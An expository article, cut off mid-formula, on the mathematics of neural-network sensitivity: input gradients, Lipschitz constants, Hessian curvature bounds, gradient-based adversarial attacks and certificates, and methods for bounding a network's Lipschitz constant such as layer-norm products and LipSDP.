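# Gradient variation and Lipschitz bounds on the sensitivity of neural networks

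## Input gradients, Lipschitz constants and Hessians

The sensitivity of a neural network is how much its output changes when its input changes slightly. The gradient of the output with respect to the input measures sensitivity at a single input and can be computed with one pass of backpropagation, the algorithm that also computes the derivatives for training. A Lipschitz constant bounds the change in output between any two inputs in a region, relative to the distance between them, and is far harder to compute. How well the gradient at one input describes the network at nearby inputs depends on how fast the gradient changes between them. A bound on the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, limits that rate.

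Most research on these quantities concerns image classifiers, because a change too small to see can alter the class they assign to an image. The mathematics applies to any network whose input is a list of numbers.

### Classifiers, margins and perturbations

A classifier with k classes takes a list x of n numbers, such as the pixel values of an image, and outputs k scores called logits, one per class. It predicts the class with the highest score. The margin m is the highest score minus the second highest. For example, a classifier with two inputs and two classes could have score 3x₁ for class A and −4x₂ for class B. At the input (1, 0.5), the scores are 3 and −2, so the prediction is A and the margin is 5.

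A perturbation δ is a change to the input, again a list of n numbers. Its ℓ2 norm ‖δ‖₂ is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Its ℓ∞ norm ‖δ‖∞ is the largest entry in absolute value. A limit of ε in the ℓ∞ norm lets every pixel change by ε, so the perturbation can have a Euclidean length of up to ε√n. When n is large, this allows much longer perturbations than a limit of ε in the ℓ2 norm. The shape of the perturbation also depends on the norm. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, describe ℓ∞ perturbations as small changes to all features and ℓ2 perturbations as spread out but still localized.

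Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, define an adversarial example of x as any input x + δ whose predicted class differs from that of x. The definition does not limit the size of δ, so almost any picture of a cat is an adversarial example of a given picture of a dog. The interesting quantity is the size of the smallest δ that changes the prediction. This is the distance from x to the decision boundary, the surface where two classes tie for the highest score.

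### Derivatives with respect to the input

The difference h(x) is the predicted class's score minus one competitor's score. The predicted class outscores that competitor as long as h is positive. In the small classifier, h(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂. The input gradient ∇h(x) is the vector of partial derivatives of h with respect to the n inputs, here (3, 4), and g is its length, here 5. Many papers instead differentiate the loss, the number that training reduces, which is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability. Both h and the loss are single numbers, so the gradient of each is a vector. The derivatives of all k scores form a k × n matrix, the Jacobian, whose rows are the gradients of the individual scores.

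The loss also depends on the network's weights θ, and its derivatives with respect to θ and x are easy to confuse. Ordinary training holds the data fixed and uses derivatives with respect to θ to update the weights, while sensitivity analysis holds θ fixed and differentiates with respect to x. A separate literature uses much the same vocabulary for a different matrix, the Hessian of the loss with respect to the weights. Adversarial training, as formulated in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), needs both kinds of gradient. An inner step searches for the perturbation δ that raises the loss most, and an outer step adjusts θ to lower the loss at the perturbed input.

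### Measuring gradients and matrices

Suppose h is linear, as in the small classifier. A perturbation δ then changes h by ∇h · δ, the sum of the products of their corresponding entries. If the gradient is (3, 4) and the Euclidean norm of δ is at most ε, the most damaging perturbation is parallel to the gradient and changes h by 5ε. If instead the ℓ∞ norm of δ is at most ε, both coordinates can move by ε, and h can change by 3ε + 4ε = 7ε, where 7 is the ℓ1 norm of the gradient, the sum of the absolute values of its entries.

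In general, if perturbations are measured in one norm, gradients have to be measured in its dual norm. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks* (Jordan and Dimakis, 2020) defines the dual norm of a vector z as the largest value of y · z over all vectors y of norm at most 1. The dual of ℓ2 is ℓ2 and the dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1, so anyone who limits perturbations in ℓ∞ has to measure gradients in ℓ1.

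Small changes to many inputs can add up to a large change in the output. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) considered a linear score with n weights of average magnitude m, and found that an ℓ∞ perturbation of size ε can shift it by εmn. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs. At ε = 0.007, which in their demonstration corresponded to the smallest step of an 8-bit image encoding, the shift is about 1,054 times the average weight magnitude. They concluded that linear behaviour in many dimensions is enough to produce adversarial examples, without the extreme nonlinearity that earlier explanations had assumed. If so, the gradient at x can already reveal a network's vulnerability to them, although it can miss vulnerability that arises because the gradient changes quickly.

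Hein and Andriushchenko point out that, for a linear classifier, the distance to the boundary with one competing class is exactly the score difference divided by the dual norm of its gradient. At (1, 0.5) in the small classifier, this distance is 5/5 = 1 in ℓ2 and 5/7, about 0.71, in ℓ∞. With more than two classes, the distance to the decision boundary is the smallest of these distances over all competitors, since the class with the second-highest score may not have the nearest boundary. For a real network, the formula is an approximation. The local linearity error is the gap between the true value h(x + δ) and the linear prediction h(x) + ∇h(x) · δ.

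A matrix needs a norm as well. The operator norm of W is the greatest length that Wδ can have when δ has length 1. The Jacobian of the small classifier has rows (3, 0) and (0, −4), and it turns the circle of radius 1 into an ellipse with half-axes 3 and 4, so its operator norm is 4. When both lengths are Euclidean, the operator norm equals the largest singular value of the matrix and also goes by the name of spectral norm. (The 4 is smaller than the gradient length of 5 because h subtracts one score from the other, and a difference of two scores can change by up to √2 times the length of the change in the score vector.)

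### Global, local and anchored Lipschitz constants

The Lipschitz constant L of a function f is the smallest number for which

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L ‖x − y‖

holds for every permitted pair of inputs x and y. The global constant permits all pairs. The local constant confines both inputs to a stated region, usually a ball around one input. Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, introduced the name "anchored" for the constant that results when one of the two inputs stays fixed at the point of interest.

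These terms vary between papers. Avant and Morgansen (2021), in *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks*, use "local Lipschitz constant" for a quantity with one input fixed, called an anchored constant here. They also reserve the name for the smallest valid L and call anything larger an upper bound, whereas other authors call every valid L a Lipschitz constant. Under the looser usage, a stated constant can be larger than necessary. For example, earlier papers gave 1 as the constant of the sigmoid, an S-shaped function common in older networks, but Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, prove that the exact value is 1/4. The inequality holds with either value, but 1 overstates the sensitivity fourfold.

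Some functions have no global Lipschitz constant. For example, x² gets steeper without limit. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) states that networks built from standard feed-forward layers do have one. The exception is attention layers, the core of the transformer architecture, in which the input is multiplied by itself.

The function tanh illustrates these differences. It is steepest at 0, where its slope is 1, so its global constant is 1. At x = 2, its slope is only 0.071. Entesari and colleagues use this point as their example. The anchored constant there is below 0.582, because no straight line from that point of the curve to any other point on it is steeper. (The steepest one touches the curve near x = −0.77.) If the input can only move between 1 and 3, the local constant is 0.42, the slope at 1, and the anchored constant is 0.20. These values, which range from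 0.071 to 1, all correctly describe how sensitive tanh is at or around 2, and which one is useful depends on how far the input can move.

In this example the local constant was the steepest slope in the interval. More generally, on a convex region, meaning one that contains the straight segment between any two of its points, the Lipschitz constant of a differentiable function h with a single output equals the largest dual norm of its gradient there. Along the segment from x to y, h changes no faster than the dual norm of the local gradient allows, so the total change is at most the largest such norm times the distance. No smaller constant works, because for a tiny step from the steepest point in the direction of fastest change, the ratio of change to distance comes arbitrarily close to that norm. The region must be convex because the segment could otherwise leave it and pass through points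 where the gradient is larger.

Many networks use the ReLU, the function max(0, z), which has a kink at zero and so has no derivative there. Jordan and Dimakis extended the equality to these networks, including those with several outputs, by using a generalized Jacobian. At a kink, this is a set containing the limits of the Jacobians at nearby smooth points and all weighted averages of those limits. Software can return a value outside this set. For example, 2x − max(0, x) + max(0, −x) equals x, so its slope is 1 everywhere, but PyTorch computes a slope of 2 at x = 0. Jordan and Dimakis also proved that this error does not occur in a ReLU network for almost every choice of weights.

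### The input Hessian and the curvature bound

The input Hessian of h is the n-by-n matrix of its second derivatives with respect to the input. Multiplied by a small δ, it gives approximately the change in the gradient between x and x + δ, so its operator norm is the fastest rate at which the gradient changes per unit of distance. A curvature bound β is a number for which

‖∇h(x) − ∇h(y)‖ ≤ β ‖x − y‖

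throughout the region, with the left side in the dual norm. In other words, β is a Lipschitz constant of the gradient, and wherever the Hessian exists β is an upper bound on its norm.

For tanh, β = 0.77 is valid on the whole line. Between x = 2 and x = 1, the slope grows about sixfold, from 0.071 to 0.42. Linear extrapolation from x = 2 gives 0.893 for tanh(1), but the true value is 0.762, so the local linearity error is 0.13.

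Some researchers prefer the normalized curvature, which is the norm of the Hessian divided by the norm of the gradient. Multiplying every score by ten makes the gradient and the Hessian ten times larger but leaves the predictions and the ratio unchanged. For tanh at x = 2 the ratio is about 1.9, so at its current rate the gradient would change by its own size over roughly half a unit of distance.

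ReLU networks are piecewise linear, so their Hessian is zero wherever it exists, but their gradient jumps from one piece to the next. Because of these jumps, no finite β bounds how fast the gradient changes, and a zero Hessian at the data does not show that the gradient varies slowly. Curvature bounds therefore apply to networks with smooth activation functions such as tanh.

### Attacks and certificates

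An attack is an algorithm that searches for adversarial examples. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues computes the input gradient of the loss once and shifts each coordinate by ε in the direction given by the sign of its derivative. If the loss were linear in the input, no other perturbation of ℓ∞ size ε would raise it more. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of this kind, recomputing the gradient at each, and returns to the nearest point of the permitted ball whenever a step leaves it. Mądry and colleagues restart PGD from random points in the ball because the loss can have many local maxima there.

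A successful attack gives an upper bound on the distance to the decision boundary, so an adversarial example at distance 0.3 proves that the boundary is at most 0.3 away. Failing to find an adversarial example does not prove a lower bound, however thorough the search. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of five images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. They took this as evidence that other gradient-based attacks would do little better, but conceded that isolated higher peaks in the loss could exist.

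A certificate proves that no perturbation up to a stated size changes the prediction. That size, the certified radius, is a lower bound on the distance to the decision boundary. According to Brau and colleagues, defences without certificates have repeatedly looked effective against known attacks until someone built or tuned a stronger one. One cause is gradient masking, where adversarial examples exist but the model's gradients do not lead to them. Certificates avoid that problem, but they establish only that a prediction is stable, and a confidently wrong prediction can have a large certified radius. The usual summary figure is therefore certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least a stated size.

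### The layer-by-layer bounds of 2013

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) began both the study of adversarial examples in deep networks and the attempt to explain them with Lipschitz constants. Szegedy and colleagues reported that, for every network and sample they tried, they could find a misclassified image that was hard to tell apart from the original. To understand how this was possible, they treated the network as a chain of layers and bounded how much each layer could stretch a perturbation. A layer that multiplies its input by a matrix W and then applies the ReLU stretches a perturbation by at most the spectral norm of W, because the ReLU never increases the distance between two points. Multiplying the layer bounds gives a bound for the whole network.

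For AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, the bounds ranged from 2.75 for the first layer to 11 for the fifth. The product of the eight published bounds, which exclude the network's normalization layers, is about 790,000. Taken at face value, this product means that a perturbation of Euclidean length 0.001 could move the score vector by up to 790.

A perturbation is amplified by the full product of the layers' Lipschitz constants only if, at every layer, the direction that the layer stretches most lines up, after the ReLU, with the direction that the next layer stretches most. *Parseval Networks* (2017) notes that the product can also grow exponentially with depth. Szegedy and colleagues pointed out that small bounds rule out adversarial examples, but large bounds do not establish that any exist. Eight years later, Avant and Morgansen still described the product as very conservative, and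 the Jacobian at a single input as a local estimate that generally supports no meaningful guarantee.

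## How a bounded Hessian limits the change in a gradient

If we have a bound on the Hessian, measuring the gradient at one input lets us bound the gradient at every nearby input, and therefore how much the output can change from the first input to any of the others.

Let h be a score difference or a loss with continuous second derivatives, and let g be the Euclidean length of its gradient at x. Let β bound the curvature of h on the ball of radius r around x. The inequalities that follow from these assumptions are standard calculus, but at least two papers on robustness print incorrect versions.

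### The gradient at a nearby input

Along the straight segment from x to x + δ, the gradient changes at the rate H(x + tδ)δ, where H is the Hessian and t runs from 0 to 1. Integrating this rate gives the total change:

∇h(x + δ) − ∇h(x) = ∫₀¹ H(x + tδ) δ dt.

At every t, the vector H(x + tδ)δ is at most β times as long as δ. The integral is an average of these vectors and cannot be longer than the longest of them. For any δ of length at most r, therefore,

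‖∇h(x + δ) − ∇h(x)‖ ≤ βr.

The identity needs a gradient without jumps, so it fails for ReLU networks.

If two vectors differ by a vector of length at most βr, their own lengths differ by at most βr. (This is the reverse triangle inequality.) The gradient norm near x therefore stays between two limits:

g − βr ≤ ‖∇h(x + δ)‖ ≤ g + βr.

The gradient's length cannot grow from g to G over a distance shorter than (G − g)/β. For example, if g = 0.5 and β = 2, the nearest point where the gradient could have length 10 is 4.75 away, provided the bound holds that far out. The same inequality shows that a steep slope can lie close to a point with a small gradient only if the curvature between them is large. If the gradient has length 0.5 at x and length 10 at a point 0.3 away, the Hessian must have a norm of at least 9.5/0.3, about 32, somewhere between the two points.

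### The output at a nearby input

The local Lipschitz constant on a ball is the largest gradient norm there, so it is at most g + βr. With g = 0.5, β = 2 and r = 0.3, the gradient norm is at most 1.1 throughout the ball, so the output can differ from h(x) by at most 1.1 × 0.3 = 0.33. This bound is loose because it applies the maximum norm of 1.1 to the whole path, while the gradient norm starts at 0.5 and can reach 1.1 only at the edge of the ball.

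A second integration removes the waste. The output changes along the segment at the rate ∇h(x + tδ) · δ. Subtracting the linear prediction leaves

h(x + δ) − h(x) − ∇h(x) · δ = ∫₀¹ (∇h(x + tδ) − ∇h(x)) · δ dt.

The point x + tδ lies at distance t‖δ‖ from x, so the difference in brackets has length at most βt‖δ‖, and its product with δ is at most βt‖δ‖². The integral of t from 0 to 1 is ½. The local linearity error therefore satisfies

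|h(x + δ) − h(x) − ∇h(x) · δ| ≤ ½β‖δ‖².

By this bound, the output lies at most ½βr² above or below its linear prediction. The linear term is at most gr, so the output changes by at most gr + ½βr², which is 0.15 + 0.09 = 0.24 in the example.

The same bound equals r times g + ½βr, which is the average slope along a path that steepens from g to g + βr, as fast as β allows. Hein and Andriushchenko had used the largest gradient in the ball to prove a minimum distance to adversarial examples. In *Input Hessian Regularization of Neural Networks*, Mustafa, Vandermeulen and Kloft (2020) replaced that gradient with the average slope above.

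The function h(x) = 0.5x + x², whose second derivative is 2 everywhere, shows that none of these constants can be smaller. Between x = 0 and x = 0.3, its slope rises from 0.5 to exactly 1.1 and its output rises by exactly 0.24. For h(x) = 0.5x − x², the output rises by only 0.06, which is below the linear prediction of 0.15 by the full 0.09 that the bound allows. The Lipschitz constant of 1.1 is still correct for the first function because it has to cover every pair of points in the ball, including pairs where both points are close to 0.3.

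Other functions stay well inside the bound, and part of the slack comes from the choice of β. At x = 1, the tangent to tanh at x = 2 differs from tanh by 0.13. With β set to the global curvature bound of 0.77, the inequality allows an error of 0.38. The derivation compares each gradient only with the gradient at x, so an anchored Lipschitz constant of the gradient is enough, and Entesari and colleagues state the upper half of the inequality in that form. For tanh at x = 2, the anchored constant is about 0.50, which reduces the permitted error to 0.25. If the input stays between 1 and 3, the constant falls to 0.35 and the permitted error to 0.17.

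Any valid bound on the linearity error has to limit how much the gradient changes. Li and Yu (2022), in *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization*, state a bound that depends only on the size of the perturbation and the ℓ1 norm of the gradient at x. The function x² is a counterexample. Its gradient at 0 is zero, so their bound is zero, but the true error at distance r is r². Their proof replaces the actual change in the loss with the linear prediction, which assumes that the error is negligible before bounding it.

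### The direction of the gradient

An attack that follows the gradient depends on its direction as well as its length. Picture ∇h(x) as an arrow of length g. The gradient at x + δ is an arrow from the same origin whose tip lies within βr of the first tip. If βr is smaller than g, the arrow at the widest angle just touches the sphere of radius βr around the first tip. It forms a right-angled triangle in which g is the hypotenuse and βr is the side opposite the angle. The gradient therefore turns by at most

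arcsin(βr/g).

With g = 0.5 and β = 2, this bound is arcsin(0.4), about 24 degrees, at r = 0.1. At r = 0.3, βr = 0.6 exceeds g, so the inequality does not restrict the gradient's direction. For example, the slope of 0.5x − x² falls to zero at x = 0.25 and is −0.1 at x = 0.3, so a small step along the gradient at 0.3 goes in the opposite direction from one at 0.

The guarantee ends at distance g/β. For a fixed β, then, the smaller the gradient at x, the sooner its direction stops being informative.

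*Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (Srinivas et al., 2022) reports the gradient norm and the spectral norm of the Hessian for the loss of a ResNet-18, a common image classifier, on the small colour images of CIFAR-100. The network used a smooth approximation to the ReLU so that the Hessian exists. On test images, the gradient norm averaged 19.7 and the Hessian norm 6,062. If that Hessian average were a valid β, the guarantee on direction would end at a distance of about 0.003. The attacks in the same paper use perturbations of length 0.05 to 0.2, at least 15 times that distance. A valid β must be at least as large as the Hessian norm everywhere in the ball, not just at its centre, so the true guarantee could end even sooner.

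### Growth relative to the gradient

Suppose now that the normalized curvature is at most C everywhere, so that ‖H‖ ≤ C‖∇h‖. Moving one unit of distance then changes the gradient by at most C times its current length. The logarithm of the gradient norm changes at a rate of at most C, and over a distance r it changes by at most Cr. Taking exponentials gives

‖∇h(x + δ)‖ ≤ g e^{Cr}.

Srinivas and colleagues prove this bound in their appendix. The exponential in it is unavoidable, because the function eˣ has a normalized curvature of 1 everywhere and its slope grows by exactly the factor e^r over a distance r. The gradient's direction turns by at most C radians per unit of distance, so it turns by at most Cr radians over the same distance.

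Exchanging the two endpoints shows that the gradient cannot shrink below e^{−Cr} times its starting norm, so a gradient that is nonzero at one point is nonzero everywhere. Assuming a finite C therefore excludes any function with a peak or a valley. For x², the normalized curvature is 1/|x|, which grows without limit near the minimum. Srinivas and colleagues keep the ratio finite by adding a small constant c to the gradient norm in the denominator, but they omit c from their proof of the exponential bound. With c included, ‖∇h‖ + c grows by at most a factor of e^{Cr}, and the gradient can grow from zero.

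Integrating the exponential bound gives the relative versions of the two earlier inequalities. The gradient changes by at most g(e^{Cr} − 1), and the linearity error is at most

g(e^{Cr} − 1 − Cr)/C ≤ ½ g C r² e^{Cr}.

Vankov, Rodomanov and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing (L₀, L₁)-Smooth Functions by Gradient Methods*, prove both as a special case of a more general condition. A bound in *Computer-Aided Analysis of Gradient Descent under Generalized Smoothness* (2026) has the same squared distance and exponential factor.

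Equation (1) of Srinivas and colleagues limits the linearity error divided by g to ½Cr, with the distance r to the first power. This inequality cannot hold in all units. Rescaling pixel values from the range 0–1 to the range 0–255 multiplies distances by 255 and divides gradients by 255. The error divided by g becomes 255 times larger, but C becomes 255 times smaller, so ½Cr stays the same. ½Cr² scales correctly because it also becomes 255 times larger.

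Besides the squared distance, the bound also needs a factor of e^{Cr}. The error depends on the Hessian at points between x and x + δ, and C relates that Hessian to the gradient at the same points, which can be up to e^{Cr} times as long as the gradient at x. For eˣ, with x = 0 and r = 1, the error divided by g is e − 2, about 0.72. The printed bound and the version with r² both give 0.5, which is too small. Including the exponential factor gives 1.36, which is valid. The mistake does not affect the appendix's bound on the change in the output, gr(1 + ½Cr e^{Cr}), which includes both the square and the exponential.

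For ordinary networks, these guarantees are useful only over tiny distances. The normalized curvature of the standard ResNet-18 averaged 271, and at that value the bound allows the gradient norm to double within a distance of 0.0026 and to grow by a factor of about 6 × 10¹¹ within 0.1. Srinivas and colleagues also trained a version to have low curvature and small gradients. Its normalized curvature averaged 25.3, which allows growth by a factor of about 13 within 0.1. When they added random noise of length 0.001 to 0.1 to the input, the relative change in the gradient roughly followed the trend of the simpler estimate Cr. This supports Cr as a description of typical behaviour, but random noise rarely points in the direction in which the gradient changes fastest.

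Many functions satisfy a mixture of the absolute and the relative condition,

‖H‖ ≤ L₀ + L₁‖∇h‖,

which optimization researchers call (L₀, L₁)-smoothness. Setting L₁ = 0 gives an ordinary curvature bound β = L₀, and setting L₀ = 0 gives C = L₁. Rudomanov, Fomin and colleagues (2026), in *Descending Everest, Part II*, trace the condition to a 2020 study of language-model training, which found that curvature grew together with the gradient norm. The derivatives in that study are with respect to the weights, but the inequalities are the same. The condition also covers functions with no finite β, such as the loss in Poisson regression, a model for count data.

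An (L₀, L₁)-smooth function can also have a minimum. *Convergence of Clipped SGD on Convex (L₀, L₁)-Smooth Functions* (2025) gives the example of a multiple of cosh(L₁x), whose slope is zero at x = 0 and grows exponentially in magnitude with distance from 0.

Which condition gives the better bound depends on the distance. The usual loss of a two-class classifier is ln(1 + e^z), where z is the other class's score minus the correct class's score. According to Vankov and colleagues, this function satisfies the mixed condition with any L₁ between 0 and 1 and L₀ = ¼(1 − L₁)², so β = ¼ and C = 1 are both valid. At z = −5, where the correct class scores 5 higher than the other, the slope is only 0.0067. As z increases from there, the true slope and the two upper bounds are as follows.

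| Distance from z = −5 | True slope | Absolute bound, g + βr | Relative bound, g e^{Cr} |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.018 | 0.257 | 0.018 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 1.26 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.993 | 2.51 | 147 |

The relative bound is almost exact near the starting point, where both the gradient and the curvature are small. At a distance of 10, it is useless, while the absolute bound is too large by a factor of only 2.5.

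### Smoothness as a limit on the gradient itself

So far g has been a measured quantity. If the output is also bounded, a curvature bound limits g without any measurement. Suppose that h is defined on the whole space, that its absolute value never exceeds M, and that β holds everywhere. From x, take a step of length g/β in the direction of the gradient. The linear prediction rises by g²/β, and the true output can fall short of it by at most half that amount, so h rises by at least g²/(2β). But h cannot exceed M, which gives g² ≤ 2β(M − h(x)). A step in the opposite direction gives g² ≤ 2β(M + h(x)). Together,

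g ≤ √(2β(M − |h(x)|)) ≤ √(2Mβ).

The outer inequality is Landau's. Balazard (2020), in *Autour d'un problème extrémal étudié par Edmund Landau*, traces it to a 1914 paper and interprets it as a speed limit for a particle that has to stay between −M and M and whose acceleration never exceeds β. The particle's speed is limited because it has to be able to brake before it reaches the end of its range. A periodic curve made of joined parabolas attains the limit, so the constant √2 is the best possible.

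Landau's inequality applies to the probability that a smooth classifier assigns to a class, because that probability always lies between 0 and 1. Subtracting ½ puts it between −½ and ½, so M = ½ and the gradient norm is at most √β. If the probability at x is 0.99, the sharper form limits the gradient norm there to √(0.02β), about 0.14√β. With β = 2, the general limit is 1.41 and the limit at x is 0.2. The probability output of a smooth classifier therefore cannot be very sensitive at an input where the classifier is very confident. The inequality gives no bound for logits, which usually have no upper limit over the whole space. A linear score, for example, has β = 0 and still has a nonzero gradient.

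On a bounded domain the argument can fail because the step of length g/β may leave the domain. The particle could start at one end of its range at high speed, with no earlier moment at which it had to accelerate. On a half-line, where only one of the two steps may be available, Balazard shows that the best constant rises from √2 to 2. At the centre of a ball of radius ρ, if M and β hold only inside the ball and ρ is smaller than √(2M/β), the best bound is

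g ≤ M/ρ + ½βρ.

The first term remains even if β is zero, because a linear function can rise from −M to M across the ball with slope M/ρ. With M = ½, β = 2 and ρ = 0.3, the bound is 1.97, compared with 1.41 on the whole space. The whole-space bound applies again once ρ reaches √(2M/β), which is 0.71 in this example.

The limited range of pixel values does not by itself weaken the inequality, because a network also computes outputs for numbers outside that range. If β is derived from the weights and holds for every input, the whole-space bound is valid even for a completely black image. The weaker version matters when β holds only near the data.

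### Perturbations with an ℓ∞ limit

All the bounds on gradient change and output carry over to other norms if the norms match. When δ has a limit in one norm, the gradient needs the dual norm, and the Hessian needs the operator norm from the first to the second. Mustafa and colleagues and Entesari and colleagues both state their results in this general form. For ℓ∞ perturbations of size ε, the output therefore changes by at most

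ε‖∇h(x)‖₁ + ½β∞ε²,

where β∞ is an upper bound on the Hessian's norm from ℓ∞ to ℓ1. That norm is the largest ℓ1 norm that Hδ can have when no entry of δ exceeds 1 in absolute value.

The spectral norm can be much smaller than β∞. For the bowl h(x) = ½β(x₁² + … + xₙ²), the Hessian multiplies every vector by β, so its spectral norm is β. If every entry of δ is 1, then every entry of Hδ is β, and the ℓ1 norm of Hδ is nβ, which is n times the spectral norm. No Hessian can exceed this ratio, because the Euclidean length of δ is at most √n, and the ℓ1 norm of Hδ is at most √n times the Euclidean length of Hδ. If the function curves along only one coordinate, the two norms are equal. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 entries, so β∞ can be from 1 to 3,072 times the spectral norm.

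An analysis that uses only the spectral norm has to allow for the full factor, which is the same as treating the perturbation as a Euclidean one of length ε√n. Li and Yu limit perturbations of CIFAR-10 images to ε = 8/255 per pixel value, which allows a Euclidean length of up to 1.74. Computing the norm from ℓ∞ to ℓ1 directly can give a far smaller bound when the curvature involves only a few inputs.

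The number of inputs affects the curvature term more than the gradient term. The ℓ1 norm of a gradient is at most √n times its Euclidean length, while the corresponding factor for the Hessian is n. For CIFAR-10, these factors are 55 and 3,072. If g = 0.5 and β = 2, both in the Euclidean norm, a Euclidean perturbation of length 8/255 can change the output by at most 0.016 through the gradient and 0.001 through the curvature. For an ℓ∞ perturbation of the same size, the limits are 0.87 and 3.0, so the curvature term can dominate even when it barely matters for the Euclidean perturbation.

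## Computing an upper bound on the gradient norm

An algorithm can compute an upper bound on a network's global Lipschitz constant L from the weights alone. This bound also holds for the gradient norm at every input. The bounds that are fastest to compute are often far too large, and accurate ones require much more computation.

### The product of the layer norms

Szegedy and colleagues showed that the product of the layers' spectral norms is an upper bound on L if the layers form a chain and no activation function has a slope above 1. The bound for a score difference h uses the difference between the two relevant rows of the last weight matrix in place of the full matrix, and it is often tighter than a bound on the whole score vector.

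*Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (Scaman and Virmaux, 2018) extends the product to any network that software can differentiate. Its algorithm, AutoLip, moves forward through the network's operations. At each one, it multiplies the largest possible derivative with respect to each input by the bound already computed for that input, then adds the results. A residual block, which outputs x + φ(x), therefore gets 1 plus the bound for φ. Luo and colleagues prove that, for networks without loops, multiplying the constants along each path from input to output and adding the products over all paths gives an upper bound. Ten consecutive residual blocks in which every φ has constant 1 contain 1,024 paths, so the bound is 1,024.

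The usual way to find the spectral norm of W is the power method, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by WᵀW and rescales it until it points in the direction that W stretches most. For a convolutional layer, W is too large to write out. A first layer with 64 filters of 7 by 7 pixels, applied to a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, can have a matrix of 802,816 by 150,528 entries. Scaman and Virmaux instead compute WᵀWv by backpropagation, since it is the gradient of ½‖Wv‖² with respect to v. The power method approaches the norm from below, so stopping it early gives a number slightly too small to be a strict bound.

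Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Fantastic Four*, derived a bound that is never below the exact norm of a layer. They rearrange a filter of h by w pixels into a small matrix in four ways, take the smallest of the four spectral norms and multiply it by √(hw). The result does not depend on the size of the image. For a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, computing the bound took at most 0.034 seconds per layer, and it exceeded the exact norm by 81% in the first layer and by 2% to 55% in the others. If these 17 layers formed a plain chain, the product of their bounds would be about 60 times the product of their exact norms.

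Researchers already commonly used one of the four matrices to estimate the norm, but without the factor √(hw). For the first layer of this ResNet-18, this estimate is 4.1, while the exact norm is 15.9.

### Why the product is loose

Even with exact layer norms, the product can be far above L. Consider the network

f(x) = max(0, 3x₁) + 3 max(0, x₂).

The first layer of f triples x₁ and leaves x₂ unchanged, so its spectral norm is 3. The second layer adds the first hidden value to three times the second, so its weights are (1, 3) and its norm is √10, or about 3.16. Multiplying the two norms gives an upper bound of about 9.49 on the gradient norm. But each entry of the gradient is either 0 or 3, so the gradient norm is at most √18, or about 4.24.

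To reach 9.49, a perturbation would have to triple in the first layer and then grow by a factor of 3.16 in the second. Tripling puts all of the change on the first hidden neuron, but growing by 3.16 requires most of it to be on the second. A ReLU can shrink the change at a neuron but cannot move it to another, so no perturbation can reach 9.49.

Scaman and Virmaux calculated how large this effect is for random directions. They compared the direction in which one layer produces its largest output with the direction that the next layer stretches most, choosing the on/off pattern of the ReLUs between them that gives the largest overlap. As the number of neurons grows, this overlap tends to 1/π. If every layer stretched one direction much more than all others, the product would be too large by a factor of about π per activation layer, or about 97 for a network with five weight matrices. Real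 layers stretch many directions by similar amounts, so the gain is smaller. To compute their refined bound, SeqLip, they search for the worst pattern of activation slopes between each pair of consecutive layers and multiply the results.

The product can also be loose when the directions align perfectly. The network max(0, x) − max(0, −x) equals x, so L = 1. Both of its layers have norm √2, and the first maps its input to the direction that the second stretches most. The product of the norms is 2, which would be the network's slope if both hidden neurons were active, but only one is active for any nonzero x.

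### Why no efficient method finds the exact constant

In a ReLU network with one hidden layer, the gradient is the sum of the contributions of the active neurons. Computing L means finding the reachable on/off pattern whose sum has the largest norm, and N hidden neurons can have up to 2ᴺ patterns.

Scaman and Virmaux proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether L is below a given number, even for these two-layer networks. Their proof starts from the NP-hard problem of maximizing a convex quadratic function σᵀHσ over vectors σ with entries between 0 and 1. They construct a network whose squared gradient length is σᵀHσ when its ReLUs have slopes σ, and in which every on/off pattern occurs for some input. An efficient algorithm for L would therefore solve the quadratic problem. Jordan and Dimakis later proved that even approximating the constant is hard in the worst case. Neither result rules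 out good bounds for particular networks, and most later work is on upper bounds that are tighter than the product and still practical to compute.

### LipSDP and the slope of each neuron

The product bound uses only the fact that a layer of ReLUs never lengthens a change vector. Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, use a stronger fact about each neuron. If a neuron's input changes by u and its output by p, the ratio p/u lies between 0 and 1. This is true of the ReLU, tanh and the sigmoid, and it is equivalent to the inequality

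p(u − p) ≥ 0.

In the first example, suppose that x₁ and x₂ change by a and b, and that the two hidden outputs change by p and q. The slope conditions are p(3a − p) ≥ 0 and q(b − q) ≥ 0, and the output changes by p + 3q. Multiplying out both sides confirms that

18(a² + b²) − (p + 3q)² = 4p(3a − p) + 36q(b − q) + 18(a − p/3)² + 18(b − q)² + (p − 3q)².

The slope conditions make the first two terms on the right nonnegative, and the other three are squares. The squared change in the output is therefore at most 18 times the squared length of the perturbation, which proves L ≤ √18, and this bound is the exact constant.

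The numbers 4 and 36 are multipliers, and LipSDP is a method for finding them. It looks for the smallest ρ for which some nonnegative multipliers λᵢ make

ρ‖Δx‖² − ‖Δf‖² − Σ λᵢ pᵢ(uᵢ − pᵢ)

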